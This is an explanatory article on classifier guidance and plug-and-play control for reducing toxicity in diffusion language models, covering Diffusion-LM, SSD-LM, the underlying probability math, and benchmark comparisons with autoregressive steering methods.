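# Classifier guidance and plug-and-play control for safety in diffusion language models

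## How diffusion language models write, and what guidance adds

A diffusion language model produces text by starting from noise and cleaning it up over repeated passes. Most language models, including those behind the best-known chatbots, are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, from left to right, and do not go back. Because a diffusion language model works on a rough draft of a whole passage, a separate component, such as a classifier that scores text for toxicity, can steer the draft at every pass. Researchers call this plug-and-play control when the language model stays frozen and the steering component can be swapped for another. Its best-known form is classifier guidance, in which each pass shifts the draft towards text that a classifier labels as having a wanted attribute.

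### Two ways of writing a passage

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each position it has to fill, a model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7, and subtracting a large number reduces its probability to nearly zero. Several of the control methods in later sections work by adjusting logits in this way.

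An autoregressive model treats the probability of a passage as a chain of next-token probabilities:

p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The bar means "given". To write, the program picks a token from the first distribution, appends it, computes the next distribution and repeats. Each choice depends only on the tokens to its left. In *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022) argued that this makes it harder to meet requirements that concern the whole passage. Their examples were filling a gap between two given sentences and matching a given syntax tree, both of which depend on words further right.

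A diffusion language model is a neural network trained to reverse a fixed procedure that gradually corrupts clean text until only noise is left. To write, a program starts from pure noise and runs the model many times. In each run, called a denoising step, the model predicts the clean text from the current draft, and the program moves the draft part of the way towards that prediction.

Large diffusion language models often refine text one block at a time rather than the whole passage at once. DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, refines a block of 256 tokens, appends it to the context, and starts on the next. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) gives an average of about 12 denoising steps per block, or roughly 20 tokens per pass. Each pass takes 3.2 times as long as a single-token pass of the autoregressive model DiffusionGemma was built from,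 so DiffusionGemma is still much faster when it serves one user at a time. The advantage shrinks as users are added, and at around 32 simultaneous requests the autoregressive model starts to produce more tokens in total.

### Gaussian noise and masks

The noise can take two main forms, and the choice determines what a steering signal has to work with.

In continuous text diffusion, the model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and the noise is Gaussian. Diffusion-LM, the model that Li and colleagues built, is the standard early example. Its training procedure repeatedly shrinks each word vector slightly and adds a little random noise, until the vector is indistinguishable from a random draw. At each denoising step the network looks at the noisy vectors and predicts the clean ones. The program then mixes that prediction with fresh noise, at a slightly lower level than before:

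next draft = √ᾱ × (predicted clean vectors) + √(1 − ᾱ) × (fresh Gaussian noise)

Here ᾱ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises towards 1 as writing proceeds, so the draft goes from nearly all noise to nearly all prediction. No word is final until the last step, when the program rounds each vector to the most probable word. Li and colleagues found that rounding was unreliable because the vectors often failed to settle on a single word, so they added a "clamping" step that replaces each predicted vector with the nearest word vector before the program adds new noise.

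In masked diffusion, the noise is a mask symbol that hides tokens. A passage begins as a row of masks. At each denoising step the model outputs logits for every hidden position, and hence a probability for each vocabulary entry there, and the program fills in some of the positions. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, give the rule for the standard sampler. Let α be the share of tokens that the noise schedule leaves visible at a given moment, and suppose a step takes it from α₁ to a higher value α₂. Each masked position then has this chance of being filled:

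(α₂ − α₁) / (1 − α₁)

If a step is to raise the visible share of the text from 50% to 60%, each masked position has a 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%, chance of being filled. In a 100-token passage with 50 positions masked, the program fills about ten with tokens drawn from the model's predictions and leaves the other 40 masked. Two widely used open models, LLaDA and Dream, choose which positions to fill based on the model's confidence instead of at random.

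Once a token is unmasked, the standard masked sampler copies it unchanged into every later draft, so the token is committed. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models*, call this a fundamental limitation of the mask approach because the model cannot correct an earlier mistake. If a toxic word is unmasked at one step, the model writes the rest of the passage around it. A related weakness is that the model chooses the tokens of one step independently. Each choice depends on the draft so far but not on the other words added in that step, so two words that are each harmless can be harmful together.

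Neither problem is inherent in diffusion over tokens. DiffusionGemma uses random tokens from the vocabulary as its noise instead of masks, and it can withdraw a token it has already accepted. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026), a paper on faster sampling, explains that on a later pass the position loses its accepted status and a random token replaces the old one. Whether a diffusion language model can repair its own unsafe text therefore depends on the sampler, so claims about one model family do not carry over to another.

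Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, recounts that a cluster of continuous models followed Diffusion-LM in 2022, that almost all new research after 2023 used discrete noise, and that many continuous models appeared again in 2026. He attributes the return mainly to the fact that a continuous model's many steps are easier to compress into a few. The largest continuous model so far is Sigma, with versions of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Mardani (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, reports that it is competitive with masked diffusion and autoregressive baselines on mathematics and coding. Sigma's results also rely on classifier-free guidance, which steers by the difference between the model's predictions with and without the condition and needs no separate classifier. Because continuous models are in use again, the gradient methods of 2022, which were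 designed for vectors, can be applied to current models.

### Diffusion language models in late 2026

Open diffusion language models include LLaDA, Dream, the larger and newer LLaDA 2.1 Flash, NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, and DiffusionGemma, which O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced on 10 June 2026 in *DiffusionGemma*. Commercial ones include Google's Gemini Diffusion and Inception's Mercury series. These models are fast, but the best of them compete with small, fast autoregressive models and trail the strongest by a wide margin. DiffusionGemma writes about 1,480 tokens a second on one graphics processor, against 303 for an accelerated version of Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it derives from. It was less accurate than Gemma 4 in the DiffusionGemma Team's tests, scoring 69.1% against 88.3% on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems and 73.2% against 82.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level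 science questions. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3, released on 19 October 2026, outperforms the speed-oriented models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times faster. Those two models are much weaker than the best autoregressive models. In the October 2026 edition of its composite index, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 58 and GPT-6 Astra the second-highest, 57, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36, according to Yang (2026) in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5* reports that Mercury 3's predecessor scored 12 on an earlier version of the index, against a median of 13 for comparable models.

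### The rule behind plug-and-play control

Suppose a frozen language model and a classifier are available, and the aim is fluent text with some attribute, such as being non-toxic. Bayes' rule shows how to combine them:

p(text | attribute) ∝ p(text) × p(attribute | text)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible texts gives the true probabilities. The first factor is the language model's probability for the text, which tends to be higher for fluent text. The second is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text has the attribute.

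Suppose a user asks for an opinion on an essay, and the model has only two possible replies: "This is garbage," with probability 0.6, and "This needs more work," with probability 0.4. A toxicity classifier gives the first reply a 0.25 probability of being non-toxic and the second a 0.75 probability. Multiplying the two probabilities for each reply gives 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Dividing each product by their sum gives final probabilities of one third and two thirds, so the polite reply is now twice as likely as the rude one.

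Practitioners often want a stronger push than this, so they raise the classifier term to a power γ, the guidance strength:

p(text) × p(attribute | text)^γ

With γ = 0 the classifier has no influence, and γ = 1 gives the standard Bayes' rule. In the example, the classifier favours the polite reply by three to one, so raising γ by one triples that reply's odds.

| Guidance strength γ | "This is garbage" | "This needs more work" |
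|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 14% | 86% |
| 4 | 2% | 98% |

Strong guidance can make offensive text less likely but garbled text more likely. Suppose the model can also produce a third reply, "Work needs kindly more more", with one hundredth of the polite reply's probability. The classifier scores it 0.99 because it contains nothing offensive. At γ = 1 the garbled reply hardly ever appears. But its classifier score is 1.32 times that of the polite reply, and this ratio compounds as γ increases, so from a strength of 17 upwards the garbled reply is the more probable of the two. Strong guidance promotes the text that the classifier scores highest, whether or not it is fluent. A reduction in toxicity therefore means little without a measure of text quality. Values of γ are also not comparable across methods, since a strength of 5 in one can have a weaker effect than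 a strength of 1 in another.

No program can apply the rule by listing every possible passage, because DiffusionGemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵⁴¹ passages of 100 tokens. All practical methods therefore apply it in small steps. With an autoregressive model, each step is the next token, so the classifier has to score an unfinished sentence. With a diffusion language model, each step is a denoising step, so the classifier has to score a full-length draft that is still noisy or missing many tokens. An ordinary toxicity classifier is trained on finished text and isn't suited to either task. The methods in this field differ largely in how they handle this mismatch.

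### Why this interests people concerned with safety

The usual way to make a language model safer is to train it further. Li and colleagues objected that updating the model for every requirement is expensive, and that separately trained requirements do not combine. With plug-and-play control they do, at least on paper. To ask for text that is both non-toxic and free of personal data, one multiplies in a second classifier term with its own strength:

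p(text) × p(non-toxic | text)^γ₁ × p(no personal data | text)^γ₂

This assumes that the two attributes are independent given the text, a mild assumption when both classifiers read the same passage. When a policy changes, an operator can then drop one term, change its strength or replace its classifier without changing the language model's weights.

Yusuf and colleagues add a practical reason for leaving the base model alone. Developers increasingly share models as frozen checkpoints, and safety requirements keep changing after release, so a defence that needs retraining or a new labelled dataset each time will lag behind. They also contrast guidance with filtering, which inspects only the completed output and can block a bad answer. Guidance can in principle turn the draft into an acceptable answer. Their own method steers with a set of unsafe example texts instead of a classifier, but the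 same argument applies to classifier guidance.

The argument specific to diffusion concerns repair. Plug-and-play control of autoregressive models, or guided decoding, existed before Diffusion-LM, and Li and colleagues held that its left-to-right order prevents it from recovering from errors in earlier steps. A continuous model can revise any word until the end. A standard masked model cannot revise its committed tokens, although it can still take account of the whole draft when it fills the remaining ones. So the advantage is plausible for one family and partial for the other, and only measurements against good autoregressive baselines can settle how much it is worth. Four such baselines recur in the literature:

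- PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) uses a classifier's gradient to adjust the model's hidden activations before each token.
- FUDGE multiplies each next-token probability by a classifier's estimate that the text will satisfy the requirement.
- GeDi reweights next-token probabilities with a smaller language model that can write both with and against the attribute.
- DExperts adds to the logits the difference between a small model trained on wanted text and one trained on unwanted text.

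### How researchers measure the results

The most common test set for toxicity is RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. A model continues each opening, often several times, and the continuations are usually scored with Perspective API. This service from Google's Jigsaw unit estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a reader is to find the text toxic.

Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe under a list of hazard categories, serves as a judge for broader harms such as instructions for violence or crime. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial or malicious prompts whose outputs a judge model marks as harmful. An adversarial prompt is written to make a model produce content that its safeguards are meant to prevent. The rate depends on the judge as well as the model, so figures from papers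 that use different judges are not directly comparable. Toxicity scores can also mislead if the classifier that steers the text resembles the one that grades it, because the method may be exploiting errors that both classifiers make.

Two other metrics show how control affects the text itself. Perplexity measures how poorly a reference language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. BERTScore compares two texts by matching the vectors that the language model BERT assigns to their tokens. A high score indicates similar meaning, even when the wording differs.

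Perplexity needs careful interpretation for diffusion language models. Dieleman points out that their samplers make it easy to trade diversity for apparent quality, and that the score also reflects the strengths and weaknesses of the reference model, which is normally autoregressive. Dull, repetitive text can score very well. He cites Franca and Tong, who found the metric easy to game and concluded that researchers should not use it even when they hold sample diversity equal. Yet most of the published evidence on fluency under guidance consists of perplexity figures. A large rise under guidance is still a warning sign, but a small difference between two methods is weak evidence that one writes better.

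## Gradient guidance in continuous text diffusion

Classifier guidance began with images. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained a classifier on noisy pictures and used it to push each denoising step of a diffusion model towards a chosen class, such as Welsh corgis. They scored the results by FID, a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. FID was 26.2 without guidance, 33.0 at a guidance strength of 1, and 12.0 at a strength of 10. The stronger guidance also made the images less varied. Recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble something the model produces, fell from 0.63 for the unguided model to 0.44. In 2022, two groups applied the method to text, one with Diffusion-LM and the other with SSD-LM.

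### How a gradient moves a draft

Bayes' rule takes the same form for a single denoising step as for a whole passage:

p(next draft | current draft, attribute) ∝ p(next draft | current draft) × p(attribute | next draft)

In continuous diffusion the first factor is a Gaussian, a bell curve with variance σ² around a point μ that the model computes. The second factor is the output of a neural network and has no simple shape, so a program cannot sample from the product exactly. Dhariwal and Nichol used an approximation from earlier work. If the steps are small, the next draft lands near μ, and over such a short distance the logarithm of the classifier's probability is close to a straight line:

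log p(attribute | x) ≈ constant + g × (x − μ)

Here x is the next draft and g is the gradient. It holds one number for each coordinate of the draft, giving the rate at which the log-probability rises as that coordinate increases. Adding this line to the logarithm of the bell curve and completing the square gives

−(x − μ)² / 2σ² + g × (x − μ) = −(x − μ − σ²g)² / 2σ² + constant

This is the same bell curve with its centre moved by σ²g. The guided step therefore differs from the ordinary one by a single term:

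next draft = μ + s × σ² × g + σ × (fresh Gaussian noise)

The factor s is the guidance strength. Multiplying the gradient of a log-probability by s has the same effect as raising the probability to the power s, so s corresponds to γ in the previous section.

If one coordinate of a word vector has centre μ = 0.50, variance σ² = 0.04 and gradient g = 3, a guidance strength of 1 moves the centre to 0.62, and a strength of 10 moves it to 1.70. Late in the process, when σ² has fallen to 0.0004, the same gradient at strength 10 moves the centre by only 0.012. Much of the steering therefore happens early, while the draft is still mostly noise.

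A high classifier score does not guarantee that the output has the attribute. At a guidance strength of 1, Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier gave the wanted class a probability of around 50%, but the images did not look like that class. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that guided sampling can be interpreted as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. Under that interpretation, some of the improvement in classifier-based scores may come from fooling the classifier.

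### Diffusion-LM

Diffusion-LM is a small model with 80 million parameters and a sequence length of 64 tokens. Li and colleagues trained one version on 50,000 restaurant reviews and another on 98,000 five-sentence stories. The first version represents each word as a vector of 16 numbers and the second uses 128, so a draft review has 64 × 16 = 1,024 numbers. Training adjusts the word vectors and the denoising network together. These learned vectors worked better than random ones or ones taken from other models, and words with the same part of speech tended to lie close together.

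Rounding the finished vectors back to words was unreliable because a vector could end up between words. Li and colleagues traced the problem to their training objective, in which only the terms for the last few denoising steps penalised such vectors. They changed the network to predict the clean word vectors directly at every noise level, so that every term penalised vectors that fell between words.

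The clamping step enforces the same constraint during generation. In the earliest steps, this might force the model to choose words too soon, while its prediction is still vague. In practice, clamping at every step did little harm.

For control, Li and colleagues changed the image recipe in two ways. Their program does not shift the centre of the bell curve once. It takes the draft and moves it uphill on a combined score:

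λ × log p(next draft | current draft) + log p(attribute | next draft)

The first term measures fluency, as judged by Diffusion-LM itself, and the second is the classifier's verdict. Image methods had no such fluency term, and Li and colleagues found it instrumental for getting fluent text. Its gradient is λ(μ − x)/σ², which pulls the draft back towards the model's own prediction, and the pull grows with distance. Treating the classifier's log-probability as a straight line again, the two forces balance at

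x = μ + (σ² / λ) × g

So 1/λ acts as the guidance strength s, and a small λ means strong control. Li and colleagues tuned λ separately for each task, using 0.1 to control the grammatical type of a single phrase and 0.0005 to control a whole syntax tree. These values would correspond to strengths of 10 and 2,000 if the draft always reached the balance point.

The other change was to take three gradient updates per denoising step instead of one. The updates use Adagrad, which scales the step in each coordinate by the past gradients in that coordinate, so the raw size of the gradient matters less. Plain gradient steps were much more sensitive to their settings. To offset the added computation, Li and colleagues cut the number of denoising steps from 2,000 to 200 by skipping nine in ten, so a guided passage takes 600 classifier calls. This did not visibly harm the restaurant reviews, but it made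 the stories worse, so the story model kept all 2,000 steps for ordinary writing.

### Control success, fluency and speed

The main experiment tested five kinds of requirement. For each one, Li and colleagues drew 200 targets from held-out data and generated 50 samples per target. The semantic content task required a given fact, such as a five-star rating, and a sample succeeded only if the exact value appeared in the text. The other four tasks specified a part of speech for every word, a full syntax tree, the grammatical type of one phrase, or a length to within two words.

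The baselines were PPLM and FUDGE, both built on a small GPT-2 trained from scratch, and a GPT-2 fine-tuned separately for each task. The fine-tuned model is not a plug-and-play method, and its figures below come from beam search, which tracks several candidate sentences and returns the most probable.

| Requirement | PPLM | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic content | 9.9 | 69.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
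| Parts of speech | – | 27.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Syntax tree | – | 17.9 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| Phrase type | – | 54.2 | 93.8 | 54.4 |
| Length | – | 46.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

All figures are success rates in percent, except in the syntax-tree row, which gives F1, a score out of 100 for the overlap between two trees. PPLM ran only on semantic content because its classifier has no information about word positions. Diffusion-LM needed no classifier for length.

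FUDGE's failures show why the order in which a model generates words matters. Its classifier predicts whether an unfinished sentence can still meet the target, so once a single word breaks the prescribed syntax, every continuation gets a low probability and the classifier no longer distinguishes good continuations from bad ones. Diffusion-LM can compensate for an error. In one sample, it produced a phrase one word too long but left out the conjunction that should have followed, and the rest of the sentence matched the target tree. In another sample, the fine-tuned model produced a phrase one word too short, and the rest of its sentence was misaligned with the target.

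Two features of the experiment limit how far these results generalize. In the syntax-tree task, the parser used for guidance and the parser used for grading follow the same published design, so some of the 86.0 may come from errors common to both. The semantic-content task avoids this problem because it is scored by exact matching, and the lead over FUDGE on that task was much smaller. The training text was also very uniform, consisting only of restaurant reviews, which leaves a model few ways to fail when the target is a mention of Japanese food.

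Li and colleagues measured fluency by how well a fine-tuned GPT-2 predicted the output. Diffusion-LM's text was easier to predict than FUDGE's on four of the five tasks and slightly harder on syntax trees. The fine-tuned model with beam search produced more fluent text than both on all five.

Combining requirements is central to the safety argument, and Diffusion-LM does it by adding the classifiers' log-probabilities. When generating text to match both a given fact and a given syntax tree, it scored 69.8 on the fact and 74.8 on the tree, against 61.7 and 15.4 for FUDGE. However, it met each requirement less often than when that requirement was imposed alone, and its fluency score worsened from 3.71 for syntax control alone to 5.92, compared with 3.52 for FUDGE on the combined task. When the fact was paired with a part-of-speech sequence instead, Diffusion-LM's success on the fact fell from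 81.2 alone to 63.7, slightly below FUDGE's 64.5.

Diffusion-LM was a weak language model even by the standards of 2022. Its loss on held-out reviews was 2.28 nats per token, against 1.77 for an autoregressive model of the same size, or perplexities of about 9.8 and 5.9. On stories the gap was wider, with perplexities of about 48 and 21. (The diffusion figures are upper bounds, because the exact values would take too much computation.) Li and colleagues narrowed the gap with a model of roughly 300 million parameters and eight million additional synthetic stories, but a small autoregressive model with the same extra data still did better. The weakness is also visible in the samples, such as an unguided story about a stray cat that ends, "His parents gave him medicine to get it safe."

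Diffusion-LM took about 80 seconds to generate 50 guided samples, compared with 50 seconds for FUDGE and 80 minutes for PPLM. PPLM generated its samples one at a time while the others worked in batches, so the comparison overstates how much slower it is. Without guidance, Diffusion-LM at 200 steps was seven times slower than an ordinary autoregressive model.

Later continuous models have closed much of the quality gap. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists test perplexities of 118.6 for Diffusion-LM, 31.6 for the paper's own continuous model, RePlaid, and 22.8 for an autoregressive model on the One Billion Word benchmark of news sentences. RePlaid still needs about 20 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. MDLM, a masked model, needs 14 times as much, and the original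 study of Plaid, the continuous model that RePlaid updates, reported 64 times as much.

### Why the classifier must be trained on noise

Li and colleagues had to train each of Diffusion-LM's classifiers on the model's own noisy vectors. They used a tagger with BERT's architecture for parts of speech, a parser for syntax, and a small GPT-2-style network for semantic content.

Noise is one obstacle to gradient guidance. During most of the process, the draft is a set of vectors far from those of any word, and a classifier trained on finished text has had no training on such input. Research on images suggests how much this can hurt performance. In *GradCheck* (2024), an image classifier trained on clean pictures scored 99.2% on clean pictures but 26.65% on a diffusion model's noisy drafts. A classifier of the same design trained on the noisy drafts scored 64.1% on them and still scored above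 99% on clean pictures.

An inaccurate classifier often also gives a gradient that doesn't point the right way. *Towards Practical Plug-and-Play Diffusion Models* (2022) found that ready-made image classifiers made vague, low-confidence predictions on noisy input and so provided no meaningful gradient. A single classifier trained on all noise levels also worked poorly. Classifiers trained on heavy noise changed the coarse structure of an image, while those trained on light noise changed its details, so the paper proposed separate expert classifiers for different noise levels.

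The other reason is that Diffusion-LM's word vectors are specific to that model. A toxicity classifier built on BERT uses vectors of a different length and with different meanings, so it could not process Diffusion-LM's draft even if the draft contained no noise.

This makes plug-and-play control much less appealing for safety work. The language model stays frozen, but every new requirement needs labelled data and a new classifier trained for that model, and replacing the language model makes all its classifiers useless. Ho and Salimans had already made the same complaint about images, noting that the classifier must be trained on noisy data, which generally rules out pre-trained classifiers.

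### SSD-LM

*SSD-LM* (Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov, 2022) removes both obstacles by changing what the vectors represent and what the classifier receives. Each token becomes a vector with one entry per word in the vocabulary, +5 for the token itself and −5 for every other word. These are logits, so softmax turns the vector into a probability distribution in which the token is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as any single alternative. Han and colleagues call this representation "almost-one-hot". It needs no training, and any program with the same vocabulary can interpret it.

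SSD-LM has 0.4 billion parameters and was trained on the nine billion tokens of OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. It generates text in blocks of 25 tokens, and every token in a block can change until the last step. SSD-LM then appends the finished block to the context and does not alter it again, so a harmful phrase left in the block stays in the context for later blocks.

Each denoising step has four parts:

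1. The network takes the noisy vectors and the earlier text, and predicts clean logits for all 25 positions.
2. If there is an attribute to steer towards, the program adds the classifier's gradient to these logits.
3. It samples one token per position from the result and writes each as a fresh almost-one-hot vector.
4. It mixes these vectors with Gaussian noise, at a slightly lower level than before.

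The guided update in the second part is

guided logits = predicted logits + s × ∇f(attribute | predicted logits, earlier text)

where f is the classifier's score and ∇f its gradient with respect to the logits. Suppose the classifier's task is to recognise positive sentiment, s is 500, and the gradient for the word "wonderful" at some position is 0.004. The update adds 2 to that logit, which multiplies the word's odds against any token with an unchanged logit by *e*², or about 7.4.

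A ready-made classifier can supply this gradient if it uses the same tokenizer as SSD-LM. Such a classifier normally looks up one stored vector per token. Han and colleagues changed only this lookup, so that the classifier averages all its stored vectors, weighted by SSD-LM's predicted token probabilities. When nearly all the probability is on one token, the average is close to that token's usual vector. With a different tokenizer, the weights would be applied to the wrong vectors and the average would be meaningless. SSD-LM uses the same tokenization as RoBERTa, GPT-2 and several other well-known models, so many public classifiers are compatible.

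Noise is less of a problem because the classifier receives the predicted clean text instead of the noisy draft. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) later found that this approach also works for images. Given the predicted clean image, an off-the-shelf classifier was better calibrated at high noise levels than one fine-tuned for the purpose, and could guide generation as well or better. The methods in the next section are based on the same idea.

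The mismatch remains, however, because early predictions are not real text either. Han and colleagues printed the successive predictions for one unguided passage of 2,500 steps. At the start, the prediction was little more than "the" repeated. Recognisable phrases about a space probe emerged only after more than half of the steps, and only one word changed over the last 500. A sentiment classifier can hardly give a meaningful score to a string of repeated "the", and guidance can change little once the wording has settled.

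### Sentiment results

Han and colleagues tested sentiment control on 15 short, neutral openings such as "The movie". They generated 20 positive and 20 negative continuations of each, or 600 texts for each output length, using a public sentiment classifier trained on Twitter data as the guide. They graded the output with a separate classifier trained on Yelp reviews and measured perplexity with the largest GPT-2 model.

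The comparison included the four autoregressive baselines from the previous section and two other methods. MuCoLa steers an autoregressive model by repeatedly updating a whole passage with gradients, and Mix and Match builds text by proposing edits and accepting or rejecting them. Han and colleagues took the baseline results from earlier papers and did not rerun the baselines.

| Method | Accuracy, 12 tokens | Perplexity, 12 tokens | Accuracy, 50 tokens | Perplexity, 50 tokens |
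|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 58.0% | 113.1 | 60.7% | 29.0 |
| FUDGE | 62.6% | 12.5 | 59.1% | 8.4 |
| GeDi | 93.6% | 460.6 | 99.2% | 107.3 |
| DExperts | 87.4% | 69.0 | 94.8% | 37.1 |
| MuCoLa | 89.0% | 38.7 | 86.0% | 27.8 |
| Mix and Match | 65.1% | 264.1 | 68.6% | 122.3 |
| SSD-LM | 79.3% | 58.1 | 94.1% | 23.1 |

At 50 tokens, SSD-LM came within a point of DExperts on accuracy, with clearly lower perplexity. GeDi was more accurate than both, but its perplexity was far higher. GeDi and DExperts rely on language models trained for the attribute, whereas SSD-LM used a publicly available classifier. Mix and Match, the only other method that could use one, was much less accurate.

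SSD-LM's advantage depended on length. At 12 tokens, MuCoLa had higher accuracy and lower perplexity than SSD-LM. At 20 tokens, its perplexity was still lower and its accuracy marginally higher (88.3% against 88.0%). SSD-LM's longer texts were also more repetitive, with 46% distinct words, compared with 71% for GeDi and 56% for DExperts. Repetitive text tends to have low perplexity, so repetition may explain part of SSD-LM's apparent lead in fluency.

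The guiding classifier rated 99.0% of SSD-LM's 50-token outputs as having the right sentiment, five points more than the independent classifier did. At 12 tokens the gap was 11 points (90.5% against 79.3%), an early hint that guided text tends to score higher on the classifier used for guidance than on another. Han and colleagues also varied the guidance strength s between 0 and 2,000. Larger values raised both accuracy and perplexity, but perplexity rose only moderately when the model sampled only from the most probable tokens.

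SSD-LM was roughly on a par with GPT-2 models at general text generation. On MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text overall on a scale up to 100, it scored 97.9 in its best setting, against 96.6 for the GPT-2 of similar size. When Han and colleagues trained SSD-LM and Diffusion-LM on the story dataset, SSD-LM scored much higher on MAUVE, with 87.2 against 46.1. That comparison was not quite even, because SSD-LM started from the weights of a pre-trained BERT, and Diffusion-LM produced nonsense when they started it from the same weights.

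SSD-LM's largest drawback was its speed. With 1,000 denoising steps, it took 25 seconds to write one block of 25 tokens, which was too slow for most people to use in practice. Current diffusion language models are far faster.

### Guidance without a trained classifier

Some requirements are precise enough that no classifier is needed. In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) guided a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Plaid towards text that matches a regular expression, a formal pattern programmers use to search text or check the format of form entries. They used the update derived above for images, but replaced the classifier's log-probability with the log of a probability that can be computed exactly.

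At each step, Plaid's draft gives each position its own probability distribution over tokens. Suppose the pattern allows only "cat" and "cut", and the draft gives "c" a probability of 0.7 in the first position, "a" 0.3 and "u" 0.5 in the second, and "t" 0.5 in the third. The probability that the draft decodes to an allowed word is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5, or 0.28. For longer patterns, the program makes the same calculation by multiplying matrices, one per position, that track how much of the pattern the text has matched. The gradient of the log probability then gives the direction in which to change the vectors to make a match more likely.

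Across 180 patterns, between 68% and 96% of the outputs matched the required pattern, depending on the benchmark, with a small increase in perplexity. Kim and colleagues also found their method more reliable than existing tools that force autoregressive models of similar capacity to follow a pattern. The method could in principle enforce a list of banned phrases, since such a list can be written as a pattern, but toxicity in general can't be written that way because it depends on meaning.

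For looser attributes, most current work on continuous models has moved to classifier-free guidance. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) describes it as the most widespread form of guidance, used alongside autoguidance, a related technique. Ho and Salimans introduced it for images with the formula

guided prediction = (1 + w) × (prediction with the condition) − w × (prediction without it)

where w is the guidance strength. It avoids the noisy-classifier problem altogether. But the model must have met the condition in training, and *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) notes that this rules out adding arbitrary new conditions without retraining. An operator who wants to enforce a policy written after the model's release gains nothing from it unless the model already accepts conditions broad enough to express that policy.

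### Toxicity

Li and colleagues did not test Diffusion-LM on toxicity, nor did Han and colleagues test SSD-LM on it. The Diffusion-LM paper gives non-toxic text as an example of what users might want, and its societal impacts statement says that strong control would help to reduce toxicity. The SSD-LM paper leaves harm reduction to future work. Both papers warn that the same control could be used to produce disinformation or abuse. The early safety case for diffusion language models was therefore inferred from experiments on controlling sentiment and syntax.

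Diffusion-LM's results are weaker evidence for toxicity control than they first appear. Its most striking gains were on syntax, where the control applies to the structure of the whole sentence. Toxicity has more in common with semantic content and sentiment, and on those tasks the best autoregressive methods were close behind or ahead. The sentiment prompts were also harmless, and none of the experiments tested prompts that invite an insult, where the model's own prediction works against the classifier. Sentiment is also a poor stand-in for toxicity as a classification problem. In *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (2024), a later paper that did test toxicity, the sentiment classifier ranked a positive example above a negative one 95.7% of the time, while the equivalent figure for the toxicity classifier was 83.7%.

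*Don't Let It Fade* (2025) directly compares Diffusion-LM with other models. All the models below have 330 million parameters. Lower is better for toxicity and perplexity, and the perplexity column is for the toxicity test.

| Method | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 30.6 | 107.4 | 42.6% |
| GeDi | 22.0 | 98.8 | 79.9% |
| Diffusion-LM | 21.8 | 131.2 | 72.8% |

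Diffusion-LM's text was clearly less toxic than PPLM's and about as toxic as GeDi's, but it was harder to predict than either. This result probably overstates Diffusion-LM's performance, because the model wrote without prompts in the toxicity test and so never had to continue a provocative opening.

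## Guiding the predicted finished text

Li and colleagues had to train a new classifier on noisy drafts for each requirement. SSD-LM instead gave an ordinary classifier the model's prediction of the clean text. Image researchers introduced a more general version of this approach, diffusion posterior sampling, in 2022, and a group at Cornell University later used it to reduce toxicity in text.

### Scoring the prediction instead of the draft

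*Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022) developed the method for reconstructing images from noisy or incomplete measurements. With a classifier in place of the measurements, a guided denoising step has four parts:

1. The diffusion model takes the noisy draft z and predicts the clean result x̂.
2. The classifier scores x̂, which is closer to its training data than z is.
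3. The program works backwards through the classifier and then through the diffusion model to find how the score changes with each number in z.
4. It shifts the draft in the direction that raises the score, by an amount that depends on the guidance strength.

The method rests on one approximation:

log p(attribute | z) ≈ log p(attribute | x̂)

Suppose adding 1 to one number in the draft adds 0.2 to one number in the prediction, and adding 1 to that predicted number raises the classifier's log-probability by 3. The gradient for the draft number is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, plus similar contributions from the rest of the prediction. SSD-LM leaves out the first factor (0.2 here) and adds the classifier's gradient to the prediction instead of the draft. Including that factor requires backpropagating through the whole diffusion network at every step, which can greatly increase sampling time and memory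 use, according to *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024).

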